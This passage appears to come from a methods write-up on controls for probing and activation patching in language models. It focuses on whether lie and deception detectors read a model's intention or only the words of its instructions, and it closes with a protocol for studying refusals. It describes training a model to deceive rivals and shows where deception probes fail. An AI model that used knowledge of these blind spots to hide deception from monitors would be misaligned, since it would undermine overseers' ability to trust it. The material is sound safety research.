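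| Instruction | Intention | Verdict of a detector for "lie" | Verdict of an intention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | lie | lie (right) | lie (right) |
| Tell the truth | honesty | honesty (right) | honesty (right) |
| Do not lie | honesty | lie (wrong) | honesty (right) |
| Do not tell the truth | lie | honesty (wrong) | lie (right) |

The original minimal pairs contain only the first two instructions, so the word detector and the intention probe both score 100%. On a set with equal numbers of all four instructions, the word detector scores 50% and the intention probe still scores 100%.

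A linear probe could also use the word "not", but that isn't enough. Let W be 1 if the prompt contains "lie", and let N be 1 if it contains "not". A linear probe with access only to these two facts computes

score = aW + bN + c

and predicts a lie when the score is positive. To get every case right, it needs positive scores for "lie" (a + c) and "do not tell the truth" (b + c), and negative scores for "tell the truth" (c) and "do not lie" (a + b + c). But the first two scores add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the last two, so one pair can't be positive while the other is negative. The best such a probe can do is three cases out of four, or 75%. A linear probe that scores higher must be using something the model computed by combining the words.

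The model may have computed only the meaning of the instruction. A model that understood "do not tell the truth" but did not intend to obey could produce the same activations.

Failure on the balanced set is also ambiguous if the probe was trained only on the original pairs, because that training doesn't favour the intention over the word. Researchers should therefore retrain the probe on crossed examples before concluding that the information is missing. For example, in the game where the model should tell allies a secret value and tell rivals the opposite, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A probe for the true value, trained only on ally prompts, had an AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts in the final layer, which could have suggested that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUC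 of 1.000 on the same activations.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the crossed labels may not explain the whole improvement. Since the prompt stated the secret value, the probe could also have been detecting a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. In an instructed Gemma model, a stated value was readable by layer 4. With the inferred value, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, a delay that copying a single token can't explain.

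Crossed tests can give different results at different depths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A detector of whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

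Researchers can also vary truth independently of factors other than wording. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that lie detectors respond to disobedience, because models that have learned to be honest usually break a rule when they lie. They asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes had AUCs below 0.4, meaning they usually rated the wrong answers as more truthful. The exception had ranked true and false answers the wrong way round on ordinary role-play data.

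One of the failed probes had kept an AUC of 0.90 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, but its AUC on the bracket test was 0.032, so a probe can pass one control and fail another. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as expected from its training, and 0.976 on the role-play test. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed the bracket test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on role-play, so other confounds probably remain. All these probes read activations from the response or later, not from the pre-response position.

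Jo used an easier version of crossing, which sorts existing results by the words nearby. In the car-wash question, the activation oracle read "walk" from 64 of 102 short passages that did not contain the word and from only two of eight that did, so it was not simply repeating a word in the passage. But the wider context did influence it. When "walk" but not "drive" appeared within 25 tokens, the oracle read "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. Both words appeared nearby in 89 of the 110 cases, which left few cases that could show whether the oracle was reading the model's intention or picking up nearby words.

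### Held-out words and wordings

A probe trained on "lie" and "tell the truth" should also work on "mislead the user" and "give an accurate answer" if it detects more than particular words. To test this, researchers reserve whole groups of wordings for the test set. A random split of the prompts is not enough, because the same wording would appear in both the training and test sets.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses this method to test a last-token probe for what a user wants from a message, with eight groups of phrasings. It also includes a deliberately flawed version, in which the classes begin with different words and no phrasings are held out. The probe in that version was right 100% of the time at every layer tested, including layer 6, so a perfect score early in the network is a warning sign that the probe may be detecting wording rather than intention.

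The result can depend heavily on which wording is held out. Jayabahu wrote five versions of an honest and a deceptive instruction, trained a probe on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. At the last prompt token, its AUC for detecting the deceptive instruction ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the held-out wording and the layer. A study that tested only one new wording could have reported a result anywhere in that range.

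A probe that succeeds on new wordings does more than recognise the training words, but it may still rely on similar words, since models represent "lie", "deceive" and "mislead" in similar ways. A text-only baseline that uses sentence embeddings, tested on the same split, can show how much of the probe's accuracy such similarity could explain. Even if the probe beats that baseline, it may be detecting a request for deception that the model will not carry out.

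### Identical endings and the last token

Another control is to change a word early in the prompt and keep every later token the same. The probe reads the same token in the same local context, so it can't succeed by recognising the ending. The two versions should also have the same number of tokens, because a longer cue shifts the position of every token after it. Attention can still copy the changed word forward, as it did with the digits and colours in the maths questions, so identical endings rule out only the most direct kind of word detection.

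If two prompts must end differently, the researcher can change the last token on its own and measure the effect. Poulis and colleagues needed this control because they compared truth probes from two kinds of prompt. One was a bare statement ending with a full stop, and the other put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost at right angles. The researchers attributed this to the instruction to judge the statement, but the punctuation could also have been responsible.

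They therefore replaced the final colon of the question prompt with a full stop. The two versions gave very similar directions, especially in later layers. Both directions differed from the bare-statement direction by about the same amount, so the identity of the last token did not explain the difference.

A second control kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer". The direction was again close to the one from bare statements, so the question alone had not caused the shift. Another version kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless sentence, "Green table running bright." This moved the direction, though less than the real question did, and the probe performed about as well on other tasks as the bare-statement probe. The full effect apparently requires both a question and a cue to answer it, which is a narrower claim than the original.

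The experiment concerns whether a statement is true, not what the model will say about it, and the researchers did not analyse the models' answers.

### Labels based on what the model did

Crossed prompts and new wordings test how well the activations represent an instruction. Testing whether the activations predict behaviour requires labels based on what the model did. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labels its instructed examples by the system prompt, so a response would be labelled a lie even if the model disobeyed an instruction to lie. Its spontaneous examples come from scenarios that give the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each response was deceptive.

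The useful comparison is between prompts that contain the same cue but lead to different outcomes, such as requests to lie that the model follows and requests to lie that it doesn't. Both groups contain the cue, so a probe that detects only the cue will have an AUC of 0.5.

Jayabahu ran this comparison with probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. All the test prompts told the model to deceive a rival, and Jayabahu tested whether the probe scored higher when the model did so. The AUC ranged from 0.365 to 0.705 with new games and new wordings, and from 0.721 to 0.840 when the test prompts shared games and wordings with the training set. A probe can thus detect an instruction to deceive but poorly predict whether the model will follow it.

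Such tests need enough disobedience. If the model obeys a share p of the prompts and the researcher wants at least m cases of disobedience, the number of prompts with that cue must be at least

N = m / (1 − p)

To get 25 cases where the model disobeys, a researcher needs about 100 prompts if it obeys 75% of the time, 500 if it obeys 95%, and 2,500 if it obeys 99%. No number is enough if it always obeys. Jayabahu had too few cases in one analysis, which held out one wording at a time. Only two of the five wordings had at least 25 cases of each outcome, and their final-layer AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

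A high AUC among prompts that share a cue doesn't establish an intention, because the prompts still differ in other ways. For example, the model might lie about geography but refuse to lie about medicine, and the probe could be detecting the topic. This test therefore needs text-only baselines and crossed topics too.

### Donors that share the word or the outcome

The same reasoning applies to patching. If copying the pre-response state from a "lie" prompt into a "tell the truth" prompt makes the model lie, patching in states from other prompts can help show whether the original state encoded the word "lie" or the model's eventual behaviour.

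| Donor prompt and its outcome | Result if the state carries the word "lie" | Result if the state carries the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Lie", and the model lies | lie | lie |
| "Lie", but the model answers honestly | lie | honest answer |
| "Mislead the user", and the model lies | honest answer | lie |
| "Answer accurately", and the model does | honest answer | honest answer |

The second and third donors are the informative ones. The third tests only for the specific word, since a record of "mislead" could influence later tokens just as a record of "lie" would. The second is a stronger test because the instruction stays the same. But if the recipient stays honest after that patch, the patching itself may have failed, so the researcher also needs the first donor to show that patching can work.

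Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a related set of controls to test whether attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters carry a particular operation, such as adding times. The main patch copies a head's activation from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt that asks for a different operation. Three controls vary the donor. A *same-computation* donor asks for the same operation as the recipient but with different details. A *same-answer* donor asks for a different operation that has the same answer. A *same-prompt* donor is the recipient itself, which checks the code because the patch should change nothing.

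Quirke tested whether one head in Qwen2.5-7B carried the choice of operation in time calculations. The head looked like a strong candidate because it belonged to a set of five whose removal seriously damaged these calculations, and restoring its normal activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its activations from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. This increase alone does not show that the head transferred addition, because a donor prompt that used the same computation as the recipient, and so had no new operation to transfer, raised the log-probability by 1.338. Other candidate answers also became more likely. Together, these results show that the patch carried over the general context of the donor prompt.

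Patching another part of Qwen made the donor's answer slightly more likely, but same-answer donors could have a similar effect, and the patch changed no answers in a test on close decisions. None of the heads that Quirke tested with the full set of controls cleanly transferred an operation. The evidence still supported the claims that the heads mattered and contained readable information, but not the claim that they carried a reusable operation.

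Such a state may still exist despite these failures. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a state known to carry a task. Adding such a state raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. A patch that has to override an explicit instruction, such as one from "lie" to "tell the truth", may therefore fail even if the state carries the task.

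### Changing the words for the answer

A patch may also transfer the word the model is about to write. Researchers can separate an answer from the word that expresses it by using different words for the same answers in the donor and recipient prompts. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) did this with prompts that taught a task through worked examples. In the main task, the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another. The donor's examples used the labels "true" and "false", while the recipient's used "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

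Suppose the donor run would answer "true" and the recipient run, which is about different sentences, would answer "dog". The researchers copied the whole state at the last prompt token in one layer, which could lead to three results:

- "dog" means that the patch did not change the answer.
- "true" means that it transferred the donor's word.
- "cat" means that it transferred the donor's answer, which the recipient expressed in its own words.

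In Gemma-7B, patches up to layer 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". Patches at layers 18 to 20 switched at least 70% of the answers to "cat" with nearly all the pairs of labels tested. From layer 21 onwards, "true" gradually replaced "cat". The middle layers therefore contain the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the word for it. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar sequence.

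The state might instead have contained only a description of the donor's sentences, which the recipient's remaining layers then used to work out the answer. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the donor a different task, such as detecting negation, and used "true" and "false" in both prompts. If the state contained only a description, the recipient would apply its own task to the donor's sentences. But the output often matched the answer to the donor's task, starting at about the same layers as before. The results varied more between tasks, and Tao and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence.

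The original claim therefore held up well for an answer immediately after the prompt. It is a separate question whether the state would also control an answer that follows several sentences of reasoning.

### Paired worlds with identical candidates

Sion tested whether a model represents the path it does not choose. The prompts described small symbolic worlds in which actions A and B led along separate branches to rewards. Sion asked Gemma 4 31B to reply with the letter of the better action and recorded the model's internal state at the last prompt token. Sion then tested whether a probe could use that recording to identify a world state on the branch the model did not choose.

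In an exploratory version of the experiment, the second step had only two possible states, one on each branch, so a decoder that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. This elimination rule got both worlds in a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe. The probe's success was therefore weak evidence that the model represented the rejected path.

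Sion then split the rejected branch. Suppose it leads to states P and Q. In one world, P leads to a reward and Q to a dead end, and in the paired world these outcomes are swapped. The chosen action, the text describing its branch and the list of candidate names are the same in both worlds.

The probe compared the activation at the last prompt token with a "key" for each candidate, which was the model's activation at that candidate's name in the prompt. The keys could themselves reveal the answer if they contained information about the world. Sion therefore placed the rules that differ between the worlds after both names, where they could not affect the keys. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found the keys bit-for-bit identical.

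A decoder that uses only the chosen action, the candidates and their keys can't score above 50% on these pairs. Its input is the same in both worlds, so it must name P with the same probability, q, in each. If it always names P or Q, it is right with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second:

accuracy = ½ × [q + (1 − q)] = ½

If it sometimes names another candidate, its accuracy is lower. Any score reliably above 50% must come from information that differs between the worlds, which in this experiment is the activation at the last prompt token.

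Sion first checked whether the probe could read simpler facts. In the initial run, the probe identified a state on the chosen branch only 39.9% of the time, below the required 80%, so Sion treated its failure on the rejected branch as uninformative. With more training data and a better layer, the probe reached 88.6% on this check and 75.6% on the continuation of the chosen branch. On the rejected branch, it was right 52.1% of the time across 141 families of related worlds, which was not significantly above 50% (p = 0.18).

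When the changed rules came before the names, so that the keys could differ, accuracy rose to 70.3%. A decoder that used only the keys scored 44.5%, which suggests the probe needed both the keys and the last-token activation. Sion looked at this comparison after seeing the results, so it is tentative.

The probe's score of 52.1% means that it did not detect the path the model rejects, but the model may still process that path. A higher score would not have shown that the model simulates the path, because the changed rules are part of the prompt and the last token could contain a record of them. The proof rules out the candidate keys as the source of a success, but the wording of the prompt could still be the source.

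### Why paired scores can mislead

Sion originally planned to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, this would happen 25% of the time, so any score well above 25% would look like evidence.

But the two predictions may not be independent. Suppose a probe detects that the worlds differ and always gives them opposite answers, but assigns those answers at random. It will get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. Its paired score will be 50%, twice the supposed chance level, even though it can't predict which answer belongs to which world. In Sion's simulation of this case, the original test reported a false positive every time.

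The same danger applies to minimal pairs in deception research. If a researcher subtracts the average of the two prompts' activations from each one, the results are exact opposites. A linear probe without a constant term must then put the two prompts in opposite classes, so a random probe has a 50% chance of getting both right.

Sion scored each world separately against 50%, then averaged the results within each family. To calculate a p-value, the test randomly reverses the sign of each family's difference from 50% many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In simulations with no real signal, the test gave false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, in line with its 2.5% target.

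### A protocol for refusals

A study of whether a model settles on a refusal before its first word could combine these controls in the following order.

1. Run each prompt 50 times and have a grader read the full responses. A refusal rate close to 0% or 100% permits the conclusion that the prompt makes the outcome nearly certain, but not that the model has computed it by the last prompt token. Rates in between mean that the prompt leaves the outcome open.

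2. Build a crossed set of prompts. It should include alarming words in requests that the model refuses and in requests that it answers, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a frozen computer program. It should also include refused requests without alarming words, harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses. All prompts should end with the same tokens. If harmful requests always lead to refusals and harmless ones never do, the experiment can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, and it needs different prompts or a different model.

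3. Train a probe at the last prompt token on the observed outcomes. Choose the layer on separate prompts, and test on words and wordings left out of training. If the probe beats strong text-only baselines and shuffled labels, the activations contain information about refusal that those baselines missed. If it fails, the failure is evidence against a similar signal only if the probe can find a planted one.

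4. Calculate the AUC separately for prompts with the same alarming word, for harmful requests and for harmless ones. If it drops to 0.5 within the groups with the same word, the probe was detecting the word. If it drops only when harmfulness is held constant, the probe was detecting harm. If it stays high in all of them, it predicts refusal beyond both, though perhaps through some other feature of the request.

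5. Have the model begin refusals with one neutral code word and answers with another, and swap the two codes in half of the prompts. Label the new responses afresh. If the probe's verdicts follow the code word, it was predicting the first word. If they follow the outcome under both codes, the signal does not depend on that word.

6. Patch only the last prompt token, and only while the model processes the prompt, using requests that the model normally answers as recipients. A same-prompt donor should change nothing. If refused donors cause refusals whether or not they contain the alarming word, and answered donors with that word do not, the effect follows the outcome and not the word. Harmful requests that the model answered should also serve as donors, because refusals after those patches would suggest that the state carries harmfulness. If no donor has an effect, the researcher can conclude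 only that this patch was not sufficient, and should add other prompt positions in groups.

7. Repeat the successful patches with the same neutral opening forced in every run. If the refusals disappear, the patch worked by choosing the first words. If they remain, the state affects the response beyond its opening. Only if the refusal rate also comes close to the donor's own rate, and that rate is near 100%, do the results permit the conclusion that the state before the first word is enough to settle the refusal on these prompts.
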